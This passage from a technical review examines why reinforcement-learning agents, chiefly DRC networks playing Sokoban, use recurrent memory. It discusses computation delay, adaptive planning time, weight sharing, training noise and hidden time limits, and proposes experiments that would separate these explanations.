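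Work carried over from earlier steps can also give a poor plan an advantage. Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with a state that already contained two partial routes for the same box, one 13 squares long and the other seven. Both were two squares short of the target. The network completed both and chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter route still had two, the network chose the shorter one.

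The network therefore seems to favour the route that it finishes first or most strongly, without comparing lengths. In normal play this is usually the shorter route, since the network starts both routes from nothing. But after an unexpected change, the old route may be nearly complete when the network starts on a new, shorter one. That might be why the agent sometimes kept its old route after Bush and colleagues removed a wall.

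### When the environment keeps moving

In Sokoban, the environment does not change while the network computes. In real-time reinforcement learning it does, so slow computation can reduce the reward. Training can then directly favor agents that avoid unnecessary computation.

*Handling Delay in Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Anokin, Rishav et al., 2025) studies networks in which each layer takes $\delta$ environment steps to run. The layers run in a pipeline, so one layer processes a new observation while the next works on an older one. This lets the agent act more often, but an ordinary network with $N$ layers still bases each action on an observation $N\delta$ steps old.

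If each layer takes $\delta$ steps, an observation that is $k$ steps old can have passed through at most $k/\delta$ layers, rounded down, by the time the agent acts. With two steps per layer, for example, an observation from five steps ago can have passed through only two layers. The agent therefore cannot have information that is both completely new and deeply processed.

Anokin and colleagues handled this with temporal skip connections, which let newer observations skip some of the layers. The action then depends on recent observations processed by fewer layers and older ones processed by more. In a maze, for example, the agent can plan a route from old observations because the walls don't move, and it needs recent ones only for its own position. DRC(3,3) combines old and new results in much the same way, applying nine layer updates to the latest observation and up to $9(k+1)$ to one that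 is $k$ steps old.

Their theory links the reward lost to delay to how unpredictable the environment is. Let $p$ be the probability of the most likely next state, for the state and action where that probability is lowest. In the worst kind of environment, the reward lost to delay grows at least in proportion to $1-p^{\lceil N\delta\rceil}$ per step without skip connections, and $1-p^{\lceil\delta\rceil}$ with them (the brackets mean rounding up). For three layers that take one step each ($N=3$, $\delta=1$) and $p=0.75$, these values are 0.58 and 0.25. If the environment is deterministic, both are zero, because the agent can work out the present state from old observations and a record of its actions.

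Anokin and colleagues tested three-layer networks, in which each layer takes one environment step, on learning to move simulated bodies. In the table, a score of 1 matches an agent that acts without delay. All three versions also receive some of their recent actions as input.

| Task | One layer at a time | Pipeline | Pipeline with skip connections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
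| Walker | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Ant | 0.52 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| Hopper | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.31 |

Pipelining accounts for most of the improvement, although the first column is based on the assumption that the network would be three times slower without it. Skip connections helped in HalfCheetah and Hopper but not in Walker or Ant. Each result comes from only a few training runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

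Skip connections helped more clearly in five small Atari-style games where the environment repeated the agent's previous action 25% of the time. Across the games, agents with skip connections scored 25% to 89% of the undelayed agent's result, while agents without them scored 13% to 46%. Anokin and colleagues report a similar ordering without the random repeats, so randomness was not the only reason fresh observations helped.

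Another experiment suggests that shallow processing of fresh observations limits these agents. Anokin and colleagues trained an agent with skip connections to imitate an undelayed HalfCheetah agent that scored about 11,000. The imitator scored 7,590, close to the 7,892 that the same network reached through ordinary reinforcement learning. Learning from a stronger agent did not raise the score, so the network itself was probably too restricted to match that agent.

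Replacing one layer with a recurrent one (an LSTM) gave little benefit in the movement tasks or the Atari-style games, and adding an LSTM to the agent with skip connections lowered its game scores. Anokin and colleagues suggest that the combination may need more tuning. Another possibility is that these tasks require few long calculations whose results stay valid for many steps, the way a planned route through a maze does.

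### Choosing how long to plan

The right amount of computation also varies from one decision to the next. In *Finding the Time to Think*, Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) trained a small network, called a gate, to choose how long a planner should run. The planner uses tree search, which simulates possible futures before choosing a move, and its weights stayed fixed while the gate learned. In Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake, the gate chose between one and four frames of planning. A fast policy controlled the game until the last of those frames, when the agent made the planned move.

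The planner ran 32 simulations per frame regardless of the gate's output. A longer plan therefore used the same amount of computation per frame, but it combined computation from several frames into one decision. The search included the moves the fast policy would make in the meantime, so the planned move suited the position where the agent would use it.

In Speed Hex and Speed Go, the board doesn't change while the player thinks, but thinking uses up the player's clock. When the clock runs out, the fast policy plays the rest of the game. The table compares the gate with the best planning budget that was fixed throughout a game.

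| Game | Best fixed budget | Learned gate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pac-Man, score | 2,149 | 2,370 |
| Tetris, score | 27.6 | 45.6 |
| Snake, score | 14.91 | 16.54 |
| Speed Hex, expected result | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Speed Go, expected result | 0.51 | 0.59 |

The gate's choices fit the idea that slow results lose value when the situation changes quickly. In Pac-Man, it usually chose one frame when a ghost was near and four when the ghosts were far away. In Tetris, it planned for longer on crowded boards, where a badly placed piece does more harm. In the two clock games, it used the shortest search far more than the others when it had 300 units of time, but used the search lengths more evenly when it had 4,100.

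Training can therefore teach an agent to use less computation when computation is penalised. The Sokoban agents had no such incentive, because they were penalised for moves but not for layer updates. In the work by Muppidi and colleagues, each search starts from the current position, so the gains come from choosing when to plan and not from keeping the results of an earlier search. This means the gate is not an example of recurrent state either.

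## Does reusing the same weights make recurrent solutions easier to learn?

A recurrent network reuses the same weights in successive layer applications, which is called parameter sharing. This reuse could make the network easier to train, whether or not it needs memory. DRC(3,3) shares weights within an environment step by running the same three layers for three ticks. It also shares them across steps by running those layers again on the state left by the previous step.

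A feedforward agent also uses the same weights at every environment step, but it passes no result from one step to the next, so the applications don't form a chain. Resetting a DRC's state at every step breaks the chain between steps but leaves the chain within each step intact. DRC(9,1) runs nine different layers once each, so it reuses no weights within a step, but it still carries its state to the next step.

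### What sharing could do for learning

Sharing weights gives a network more depth for the same number of weights. Each DRC layer has about 145,000 weights, so nine separate layers have about 1.3 million. Three layers run three times reach the same depth with about 435,000. A network with fewer weights has fewer ways to fit its training levels by accident, and may need fewer levels to learn a rule that works on new ones.

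Sharing also favours rules that work when repeated. In the corridor example, a filter that marks the free squares next to marked ones can trace a route of any length if the network keeps applying it. Nine separate layers would each have to learn their own copy of this filter, and the later copies are useless until the earlier ones work, because no marks reach them. Suppose that at some point in training each layer has a 90% chance of having learned the filter, independently of the others. The probability that every layer has learned it is then 39% for nine separate layers and 73% for three shared layers. *Value Propagation Networks* (2018) makes the related argument that larger maps need deeper networks, and that a network with shared weights can add depth by repeating its layers.

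The third possible advantage is more gradient signal for each weight. Training uses segments of 20 steps, and DRC(3,3) runs three ticks per step, so it applies each recurrent weight 60 times per segment. (Each application also covers all 100 squares of the board.) The gradient adds up the contributions:

$$\frac{dL}{d\theta}=\sum_{t=1}^{20}\sum_{n=1}^{3}\frac{dL}{ds_t^{\,n}}\,\frac{\partial s_t^{\,n}}{\partial\theta}.$$

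$L$ is the training loss for the segment, $s_t^{\,n}$ is the state after tick $n$ of step $t$, and the last factor includes only the direct effect of the weights at that tick. If each tick had its own weights, each set would receive 20 of the 60 terms.

If all the terms pointed the same way apart from independent errors, going from 20 terms to 60 would triple the signal and multiply the noise by $\sqrt3$, improving the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of about 1.7. The real improvement is probably smaller. Neighbouring ticks process the same picture, so their errors are correlated, and if early and late ticks need different changes, their terms partly cancel. Adam, the optimiser that Guez and colleagues used, divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size, so the benefit should come from a more consistent direction rather than much larger updates.

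### Nine layer updates arranged three ways

Guez and colleagues compared three DRC agents that each perform nine layer updates per step. The weight counts below are estimates from the size of one layer, and the state sizes are for a 10×10 board.

| Agent | Weights in recurrent layers | Uses of each weight per segment | Numbers carried to the next step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DRC(1,9) | 0.14 million | 180 | 6,400 |
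| DRC(3,3) | 0.43 million | 60 | 19,200 |
| DRC(9,1) | 1.30 million | 20 | 57,600 |

On the unfiltered levels, DRC(9,1) learned more slowly than DRC(3,3) at first but finished with a similar success rate, and DRC(1,9) did worse than both. When Guez and colleagues trained DRC(3,3) and DRC(9,1) directly on medium levels, DRC(9,1) again started more slowly, but after a billion steps it solved 94% of test levels against 91.5% for DRC(3,3). DRC(9,1) also solved 80% of the hard levels.

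This is decent evidence that repeating layers within a step speeds up early learning. This repetition may explain part of DRC(3,3)'s early lead over the feedforward agents, which have no repeated layers. But the comparison doesn't suggest that sharing weights produces a better final agent. On medium levels, the agent without repeats failed about 30% less often, and the agent with the most repeats did worst on unfiltered levels.

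The three agents differ in more than weight sharing. DRC(9,1) carries three times as much state as DRC(3,3) and has three times as many recurrent weights, which might slow its early learning and improve its final performance. DRC(1,9) has only a single layer with 32 channels, so its poor result may come from too little capacity rather than too much repetition. All three agents carry state between steps, so comparing them doesn't measure the benefit of carrying it over.

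### Where the different versions keep their plans

Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC(1,9) and DRC(9,1) for 100 million steps. DRC(1,9) solved 84.9% of unseen ordinary levels, and DRC(9,1) solved 94.2%. Probes could decode the planned movements of the agent and the boxes from both networks, and both networks' decoded plans became more accurate during thinking steps.

Five thinking steps let DRC(9,1) solve an extra 5.3% of medium levels, but DRC(1,9) only an extra 0.8%, although each network performed 45 more layer updates. If extra time helped mainly because a network had learned one rule to repeat, DRC(1,9) should have gained the most, since it only repeats one layer. Its plan improved, but perhaps a single layer couldn't hold a plan good enough to solve many more of these levels.

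The probes could read plans from all three layers of DRC(3,3), but in DRC(9,1) they could do so reliably only from later layers (6 to 8 for the boxes, 8 and 9 for the agent). Bush and colleagues also found that DRC(9,1) took more environment steps to form its plans than the other two versions. A possible reason is that a layer in DRC(9,1) receives its own earlier output only once per environment step, while a layer in DRC(3,3) receives it three times and the layer in DRC(1,9) nine times. If a plan grows mainly through a layer's connections to itself, it will grow more slowly in DRC(9,1), even though all three networks do the same number of updates.

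Separate weights let the layers specialise. When Bush and colleagues edited the planned box movements in DRC(9,1), the edits worked much better in layer 6 than in layer 8, although the probes read those movements somewhat more accurately from layer 8. The researchers suggest that the network changes its box plan in layer 6, while the last layers compute how the agent should carry it out. Specialising like this is harder when the same weights are used for every function, which might be one reason DRC(9,1) eventually overtook DRC(3,3) on medium levels.

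A network can also learn to plan in stages without sharing weights between layers. Bush and colleagues trained a ResNet of 24 blocks, each with its own weights and no memory. Probes for box movements became more accurate up to about the tenth block, and those for the agent's movements up to about the sixteenth. In two of four published examples, the network had a complete, correct box plan by the tenth block. Sharing weights may still make a repeated procedure easier to learn.

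### Learning from fewer levels

If sharing weights reduces the data a network needs, it should matter most when there are few training levels. Guez and colleagues trained DRC(3,3) and DRC(1,1) on subsets of the unfiltered levels and measured the generalisation gap, which is the success rate on training levels minus the rate on test levels. With 10,000 training levels, the gap was 6.5 percentage points for DRC(3,3) and 33.5 for DRC(1,1). They found much the same pattern in Boxworld.

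The difference is large, but it doesn't isolate the effect of sharing weights. DRC(3,3) repeats its layers and DRC(1,1) does not, but DRC(3,3) also has two more layers, about 300,000 more weights and three times as much state. It performs nine layer updates per step instead of one, and Guez and colleagues estimate that it needs about three times as much computation. A network too shallow to work out a route may have to memorise which moves succeed on its training levels, which could produce a large gap even if the deeper network didn't share weights.

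The smaller gap also can't come from having fewer weights, because DRC(3,3) has more. It doesn't come only from the two agents having collected different experience either, because when Guez and colleagues trained both networks to imitate an expert on the same kind of data, DRC(3,3) still generalised better, although the training errors on small datasets were similar. Training DRC(3,3) and DRC(9,1) on 10,000 levels would be a better test of weight sharing, since both perform nine updates per step, but Guez and colleagues don't report this comparison.

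### Repetition needs gates

Reusing weights can also make training harder. Guez and colleagues replaced the ConvLSTM in DRC(3,3) with two simpler modules. The simplest has no memory cell and no gates:

$$h_d^{\,n}=\tanh\big(W_1*i_t+W_2*h_{d-1}^{\,n}+W_3*h_d^{\,n-1}+b\big),$$

where $*$ is convolution and the $W$s and $b$ are the layer's weights. The other multiplies this output by an output gate, as the ConvLSTM does, but still has no memory cell.

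The ungated version was unstable, and its results varied widely between runs. The gated version performed almost as well as the full ConvLSTM, despite having half as many weights. Guez and colleagues conclude that some gating is essential.

A likely cause of the instability is that small effects build up when a network repeats the same operation. If each tick multiplies a small change in the state by 1.05, the 60 ticks of a training segment multiply it by about 19. With different weights at each layer, factors above and below one might partly balance, but reused weights tend to keep growing the change or keep shrinking it. Gates let a network adjust the factor based on the state.

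*Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning* (2024) describes a similar failure in a planning network with 600 layers. The network normally applies a softmax to its transition weights, which makes them positive and add up to one. Each layer then averages values and can't keep amplifying them. Without the softmax, the gradients exploded and the network failed every task.

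The gated module's success without a memory cell also fits the finding that DRC(3,3) carries most of its plan in its layers' outputs rather than its cells. But the ablation doesn't show whether the ungated version failed because it repeated layers within a step or because it carried state between steps. The ungated version also had only a quarter of the ConvLSTM's weights, though the gated version did well with half, which suggests that size wasn't the main problem. Training the ungated version with its state reset at every step would help separate the effects of repeating layers and carrying state, because the longest chain of ticks would fall from 60 to three.

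### Why sharing does not explain carry-over by itself

All the proposed advantages of sharing weights within a step remain if the network resets its state between steps. A reset DRC(3,3) has the same weights, can learn the same repeated rule, and still applies each recurrent weight 60 times per training segment. Sharing could therefore help an agent learn faster even if the agent has no use for memory between steps.

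*Value Iteration Networks* (2016) provides direct evidence for this objection. It compares the kind of memoryless planner that learned fastest early in training in Gridworld with a version that has separate weights for each repetition of the Bellman update. In the test, the agent must reach a goal on 16×16 maps without hitting obstacles.

| Training data used | Success with shared weights | Success with separate weights |
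| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 98.2% | 91.9% |
| 50% | 99.4% | 95.2% |
| 100% | 99.3% | 95.6% |

The benefit of sharing weights, measured in percentage points, is largest with the least data, as one would expect if separate weights need more examples. But the version with separate weights failed at least four times as often at every data size, so more data did not remove the difference. Sharing helps this planner even though the planner has no memory between steps.

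Carrying state between steps does add one kind of gradient signal. If the state is reset at each step, each of the 60 applications of a weight can affect only the action chosen at its own step, which gives 60 application-action pairs. If the state carries over, an application can also affect every later action in the segment, which gives 630 pairs. Many of the extra terms may be weak or noisy, though, and they come from linking the steps, so a network with separate weights for each tick would also benefit.

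A more promising reply is that sharing weights between ticks within a step makes carry-over easier to learn. In DRC(3,3), the second and third ticks start from an unfinished state and improve it. The first tick of the next step can continue this with the same weights. Even if the state is reset between steps, DRC(3,3) trains the weights that read the old state, because its second and third ticks use them. DRC(9,1) can train those weights only if it carries its state between steps, because with resets they always receive zeros and so get no gradient.

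Results from supervised learning give some support to this reply. *Gated Recurrent Transformers* (2026) traces layers with tied weights back to Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams in 1986, and cites a finding that such models do better than ordinary ones with the same number of weights but worse with the same amount of computation. On hard Sudoku puzzles, the advantage can be much larger. In *Equilibrium Reasoners*, Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026) compared a network of 42 separate blocks with one that repeated two blocks 21 times. Both got about 94% of the training puzzles right, but the network with separate blocks solved 2.6% of new puzzles and the repeated one solved 32.6%. Accuracy rose to 74.7% when they ran the repeated network 16 times as long, starting each training segment from the state left by the previous one and updating the weights after every segment. This is close to carry-over,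 except that the puzzle stays the same. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) also describes repeated layers as encouraging a reusable update rule. But in the more recent *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026), transformers with separate weights did slightly better than those with repeated layers at the two smallest compute budgets, and worse at the three larger ones.

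The Sokoban board changes between steps, so a rule that refines a plan for a fixed board may not be enough. After a push, the network also has to remove the completed move from its plan, and DRC(3,3) has filters that do this. A network whose state is reset between steps would not need to learn these filters.

Agents can also learn to use carried state without repeats within a step. DRC(9,1) and DRC(1,1) have no such repeats, but five thinking steps helped DRC(9,1) more than they helped DRC(1,9), and DRC(1,1)'s plan also improved with thinking steps. If sharing weights within a step matters for carry-over, it probably affects only how quickly an agent learns to use its state.

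### An experiment that would separate the two effects

Testing the reply would take four agents, all with three layers and three ticks per step. Two would use the same weights at every tick, and two would have a separate set for each tick. In each pair, one agent would carry its state between steps and the other would reset it, in training as well as in testing. Unlike DRC(3,3) and DRC(9,1), these agents would all have the same wiring and the same amount of state. The quantity of interest is the difference between two benefits:

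$$\big(J_{\text{carry}}-J_{\text{none}}\big)_{\text{shared}}-\big(J_{\text{carry}}-J_{\text{none}}\big)_{\text{separate}}.$$

If sharing weights only makes planning within a step easier to learn, it should help agents that carry their state between steps about as much as agents that reset it. If it also makes carrying state over easier to learn, it should help the carrying agents more, at least early in training. The agents with separate weights would have about three times as many recurrent weights, so the experiment would also need a wider shared network to check that size doesn't explain the result.

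Another test would take less compute and use only the two agents trained with resets. The experimenter would stop resetting their states and give them thinking steps, during which the picture stays the same. If a learned update rule can continue past the point where the state used to be reset, the agent with shared weights should solve more levels without further training. The agent with separate weights should get worse, because the weights for its first tick were trained only on blank states.

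The experimenter could then let both agents play normally with their state carried over. If the agent with shared weights improved during thinking steps but played worse once the board began to change, its rule could continue a calculation but could not update an old plan after a move. The agent could then still learn something from training with carried-over state, even though it needed no new weights. Guez and colleagues, Bush and colleagues, and Taufeeque and colleagues report neither experiment.

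## Does noise in training push agents towards memory?

In the explanations so far, the network's calculations are correct but take time. Noise is a different reason to keep old results. If each new calculation contains errors, an agent may do better by averaging it with earlier ones or by sticking to a decision it has already made.

Training can involve several kinds of noise, and they predict different things.

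| Source of noise | What memory could do | Where reliance should appear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Randomly drawn actions, encouraged by the entropy bonus | Keep a choice between equal options | Near ties |
| Errors in the network's own estimates | Average the errors, or avoid repeating a mistake | On difficult or unfamiliar boards |
| Random changes to observations | Average several observations | In agents trained with the most noise |
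| Errors in the gradient | Nothing useful | Differently in each training run |

The entropy bonus gives agents a small reward for acting randomly during training. Random actions don't hide information, because the next observation shows where each action led, so the best policy can still be memoryless. If random changes to the observations hide information, the task is no longer fully observed. The Sokoban agents received exact pictures, so observation noise can't explain why they rely on their recurrent state.

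### Averaging out errors

Suppose a network estimates some fixed quantity at every step, and each estimate $x_t$ is the true value plus a random error with variance $\sigma^2$. A recurrent network can keep a running average,

$$h_t=a\,h_{t-1}+(1-a)\,x_t,$$

where $a$ is the weight on the old average. (In this formula, $x$ and $a$ don't stand for the environment's state and the action.) If the errors are independent, the variance $V$ of the average settles where $V=a^2V+(1-a)^2\sigma^2$, which gives

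$$V=\frac{(1-a)^2}{1-a^2}\,\sigma^2=\frac{1-a}{1+a}\,\sigma^2.$$

With $a=0.8$, the variance falls to a ninth and the typical error to a third.

The errors would be independent if something outside the network added fresh noise at every step. A feedforward network's own errors aren't like that. It makes the same error every time it receives the same picture, and successive Sokoban pictures are almost identical, so its errors on them are probably very similar. If errors $k$ steps apart have a correlation of $\rho^k$, the variance becomes

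$$V=\frac{1-a}{1+a}\cdot\frac{1+a\rho}{1-a\rho}\,\sigma^2.$$

With $a=0.8$ and $\rho=0.9$, the average keeps 68% of the original variance instead of 11%. If $\rho=1$, averaging achieves nothing.

An average also lags behind a changing quantity. If the true value rises by one at every step, the running average with $a=0.8$ ends up four behind. A better method predicts the change and then corrects the prediction with the new observation, as a Kalman filter does. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven, 2026) shows how a recurrent state can do this for a system with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise. The ideal recurrent state tracks how the expected future cost changes with the system's position, using a Kalman estimate of that position. If the sensors are exact and show everything, the current observation and the time determine this rate of change,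 so a memoryless network could compute it too.

### Sticking to a choice

An agent stands midway between two equal goals, each five squares away. It takes 25 steps on average to reach a goal if it picks a direction at random on every square, but only five if it picks once and remembers the choice.

But a good memoryless agent would keep going the way it first moved instead of picking at random on every square. After one move, one goal is four squares away and the other is six. With a discount factor of 0.97, turning round would make the reward worth about 6% less. The agent's position already shows which way it went, so memory helps only if the agent can't tell that one direction is now better.

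The next table shows how much this matters, on the assumption that a memoryless agent moves towards the nearer goal with a fixed probability after leaving the middle square.

| Chance of moving towards the nearer goal | Average steps |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 25.0 |
| 60% | 14.6 |
| 75% | 8.5 |
| 90% | 6.0 |
| 100% | 5.0 |

An agent that gets the direction right 90% of the time loses only one step to indecision, so memory would help it very little.

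The entropy bonus is probably too weak to cause much indecision by itself. In the Sokoban replication, Taufeeque and colleagues used a weight of 0.01. If nothing else made the policy random, the odds of choosing the better of two moves would be roughly $e^{\Delta/0.01}$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in return. Turning back lowers the return by about 0.2, so the odds would be hundreds of millions to one. The agent would waver only if it badly misjudged the two moves.

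Observation noise can cause that kind of misjudgement. In one task from *Hysteresis-Based RL* (de Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw, 2022), a vehicle moves forward and has to steer past an obstacle. The trained policy was memoryless and steered left or right depending on which side of the centre line the vehicle was on. The researchers then added noise of magnitude 0.1 to the measured sideways position. Vehicles that started 0.15 to either side still got past, but one that started in the middle crashed because the measurements kept putting it on different sides of the line. A fixed preference for one side wouldn't solve this in general, since it would only move the line where the policy switches.

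Their solution is to remember which route the vehicle is taking. They train a separate policy for each route, on regions that overlap around the line, and switch only after the vehicle has clearly crossed over. This made the vehicle robust to the noise. But the researchers built this memory in by hand, so their result shows that committing to a route is useful under noise, not that an agent would learn to do it.

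### Competing plans in Sokoban

Recurrent state doesn't always make an agent commit to one path. In the level with two equally good paths, Taufeeque and colleagues' DRC(3,3) turned back after three steps and took the other path. The detour added six steps, or 0.6 points in penalties. When the agent turned back, its current path was already six steps shorter than the other, so a memoryless agent with reasonable estimates would have kept going.

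The recurrent state seems to have caused the agent's indecision here, but it can also prevent indecision, since a single edit to the state on the first step stopped the agent from turning back. Perhaps the network began with two weak plans, and the edit strengthened one enough to suppress the other.

Taufeeque and colleagues describe two other levels in which the agent fails to settle on a plan. In one, it never stops trying to put two boxes onto the same target. In the other, it walks back and forth several times before its first push, but with six thinking steps it goes straight to the correct box. Thinking steps don't remove randomness from the actions, so this hesitation probably came from an unfinished plan. These are single examples, but they suggest that the network commits to a plan by finishing its calculation, and that memory alone isn't enough.

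### Avoiding a repeated mistake

If the network has misjudged the situation, sticking to its first choice makes things worse. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with FashionMNIST, a collection of clothing pictures in ten categories. The agent sees a picture and guesses its category. It loses one point for each wrong guess and has to keep guessing on the same picture until it is right.

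The picture determines the answer, so the task is fully observed and the best policy always gives the correct category. But a trained network misclassifies some new pictures. When this happened, the agent that Ghosh and colleagues trained with DQN, a standard method, repeated the same wrong guess at every step. They compared it with two agents that used their history. One guessed at random after its first mistake, and the other tried the remaining categories in order of likelihood. Both did better than the DQN agent on new pictures, although all three performed equally well on the training pictures.

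Ghosh and colleagues call this implicit partial observability. The picture contains the answer, but an agent that can't read it reliably is in nearly the same position as one that can't see it. Memory can therefore improve performance in a fully observed task without adding serial depth.

It's less clear that training would produce this kind of memory. In the guessing task, the memory didn't help on the training pictures, so there was no reason for ordinary training to strengthen it. Sokoban agents are more likely to make mistakes during training, because they see each of the 900,000 levels only a few dozen times on average in 2 billion steps. But a failed attempt in Sokoban usually moves a box, so the next picture is different and even an agent without memory may choose differently. Remembering failures should therefore help mainly when the agent returns to exactly the same board.

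### Randomised pictures and robot arms

The best evidence that noise in training increases reliance on recurrent state comes from simulated robot arms. In *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019) studied agents that had to move the end of an arm to within 10 cm of a target. Domain randomisation varies the simulator's properties during training so that the agent will also cope with the real world.

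The researchers used two robots, Fetch and Jaco. In the Fetch task, the target is somewhere on a table. In the harder Jaco task, it can be anywhere in a three-dimensional region. All agents received a 64×64-pixel camera image, and some also received joint readings, such as angles and velocities. For agents trained with randomisation, the researchers changed the colours and textures of everything except the target at the start of every episode and again at every step.

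Every agent had two convolutional layers followed by an LSTM, and the researchers trained five copies in each condition. They then fixed the LSTM's state at its average from normal operation. The table shows the share of test targets that the agents reached within 20 steps, with the simulator set to its standard colours.

| Robot and inputs | Randomised training | Normal state | Fixed state | Drop in points |
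| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fetch, picture only | No | 100.0% | 98.8% | 1.2 |
| Fetch, picture and joints | No | 100.0% | 99.0% | 1.0 |
| Fetch, picture only | Yes | 98.3% | 65.8% | 32.5 |
| Fetch, picture and joints | Yes | 99.7% | 83.8% | 15.9 |
| Jaco, picture only | No | 99.5% | 91.9% | 7.6 |
| Jaco, picture and joints | No | 99.5% | 94.3% | 5.2 |
| Jaco, picture only | Yes | 65.0% | 42.2% | 22.8 |
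| Jaco, picture and joints | Yes | 99.1% | 74.6% | 24.5 |

Fixing the state lowered success by 1 to 8 points in agents trained without randomisation and by 16 to 33 points in agents trained with it. The colours didn't change during this test, so the second group still relied on memory after the noise had gone. Training with noise had evidently led them to use the LSTM in a way they couldn't abandon, even when a single picture was easier to read.

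Averaging explains some of these results. Joint readings give the agent its arm's position without the noisy picture, so they should reduce the need to average. They halved the drop for Fetch, though not for Jaco. Dai and colleagues also found that nearly all the agents still performed well after the LSTM's weights were reset to their random starting values. Agents that rely on memory could still do this if they use it to keep a running average, which needs very little training. The LSTM's biases started at zero, which leaves its gates about half open, so an untrained LSTM already mixes old and new values in roughly equal parts. With $a=0.5$, that would reduce the variance of independent errors to a third.

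The experiment has some limitations. Fixing the recurrent state at its average may disrupt the agents trained with randomisation more if their states normally vary more. All the agents had an LSTM, so the results measure how much they rely on it but don't show whether having one improves performance. The arm can also block the camera's view of the target, so the task isn't quite fully observed even without randomisation.

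### Noise or a hidden variable?

Randomised values act as noise that an agent can average over if the simulator redraws them at every step. If it draws them once per episode, they are a hidden variable that the agent can try to infer. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) analyses per-episode randomisation of physical properties such as friction. The agent doesn't know the values of these properties, so the best policy generally depends on the history, even though it wouldn't if the values were known. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) uses the same model.

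In the robot-arm experiment, the colours changed at every step and had no effect on how the arm moved, so there was no lasting property to infer. Noise is therefore the more likely explanation. The randomisation may not have hidden much, since the target kept its colour and a good enough network could perhaps have found it in any single picture. But changing the background probably made the network's errors vary more from one step to the next, which makes averaging more effective at reducing them.

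Dai and colleagues also trained agents whose colours changed only between episodes. Averaging should help these agents less, because errors caused by an unusual colour scheme would last for the whole episode. Dai and colleagues don't report the effect of fixing these agents' state, but if it did as much damage, averaging would be a poor explanation.

### Gradient noise and the missing experiment

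Each update in Taufeeque and colleagues' training uses 5,120 environment steps, a tiny sample of possible play, so the weights move partly at random. An agent can't cancel the resulting errors by averaging old results with new ones, because the same faulty weights produce both. Random changes to the weights could still leave the agent relying on its state without benefiting from it.

Gradient noise is unlikely to be the main reason these agents use memory, though it may influence the details. All five DRC(3,3) networks in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* stored and extended plans in much the same way. If their reliance on memory had arisen by chance, it should look different in each training run.

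No published experiment seems to vary noise during training and then measure reliance on recurrent state in a fully observed task. In Sokoban, researchers could train DRC(3,3) with different entropy bonuses, or with image noise that changes either at every step or only between episodes. They could then switch the noise off and reset each agent's state to measure its reliance. If agents use memory to average out noise, reliance should be greatest when the noise changes at every step. If they use it to commit to one of several nearly equal options, a larger entropy bonus should increase reliance mainly on levels with such options.

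*Recurrent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Chemotherapy Control under Partial Observability* (2026) compares agents with and without recurrence. All of them performed competitively when they could see the full state. When the researchers hid the number of normal cells and added noise to the observations, the gap between the two groups widened, and the agents without recurrence often lost their earlier gains. This is evidence that memory provides little benefit in the fully observed version of that task. But the researchers made both changes together, so the results don't show how much noise alone contributes.

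*Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (2022) varies the randomness of actions from none to complete, but only when testing trained networks. At every level of randomness, the recurrent state contained more information about the hidden part of the environment as training went on. The networks could therefore track that information even when their actions were random, but the experiment doesn't show whether random actions during training make an agent more dependent on its state.

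## Could the state be tracking hidden variables, or be used without any benefit?

The explanations so far assume that Sokoban hides nothing from the agent and that the agent benefits from using its recurrent state. Both assumptions could be wrong. The picture shows the whole board but not how many steps remain before the 120-step limit.

### The hidden time limit

If a task really ends after a fixed number of steps, the remaining time is part of its state, as Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) argue in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*. The same board then has a different future with five steps left than with fifty, so an agent that sees only the board faces a partly observed task.

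In one of their examples, the agent can stay where it is for no reward or jump into a trap. The jump earns one point, but every later step in the trap loses a point. The best policy is to jump at the last step before the time limit. An agent that doesn't know how much time is left does best by never jumping. If the time limit is always the same, a recurrent agent could solve the problem by counting its steps.

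In Sokoban, the time limit matters little early on because the discount factor is 0.97. Placing the last box and completing the level earn 11 points together. The table shows the present discounted value of the points the agent would lose by finishing just after the limit.

| Steps left | Present value of the lost 11 points |
| --- | --- |
| 120 | 0.3 |
| 90 | 0.7 |
| 60 | 1.8 |
| 30 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 8.1 |

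A typical solution takes 30 steps, so the agent usually finishes with about 90 steps left. The limit matters much more near the end of an unsolved level, but even there a clock would rarely change the best move. The agent can't save points by standing still, because every move carries the same penalty. The only gain would come from taking a quick reward that it would otherwise leave. For example, with eight steps left and twenty needed to finish, it should push a box onto a nearby target even if that permanently blocks another box. That push earns less than one point after discounting.

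A counter is also less informative in the replication's training, where the limit varied at random between 91 and 120 steps. An agent that counted its steps would know that the episode can't end before step 91, but not the exact limit. The chance that the current step is the last rises from 1 in 30 at step 91 to certainty at step 120.

Pardo and colleagues compared agents with and without the remaining time in their input on 19 simulated control tasks, nearly all with a limit of 1,000 steps. At a discount factor of 0.99, the two often performed equally well at first, but the agents without the time input later stopped improving. As they got better, they reached the time limit more often and received inconsistent returns for similar states. With no discounting, they often did drastically worse. In Sokoban, better agents finish sooner and reach the limit less often, so if agents used their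 recurrent state mainly as a clock, they should need it less as training went on.

Counting steps might still help the critic, which estimates future reward. Suppose no more boxes can reach a target. With a penalty of 0.1 per step, the discounted future reward is −3.2 with 100 steps left but −0.9 with ten left. A memoryless critic has to give the same estimate in both cases, while a recurrent one could count steps and estimate more accurately. More accurate estimates make the policy gradient less noisy, so counting could speed up learning without changing the best move.

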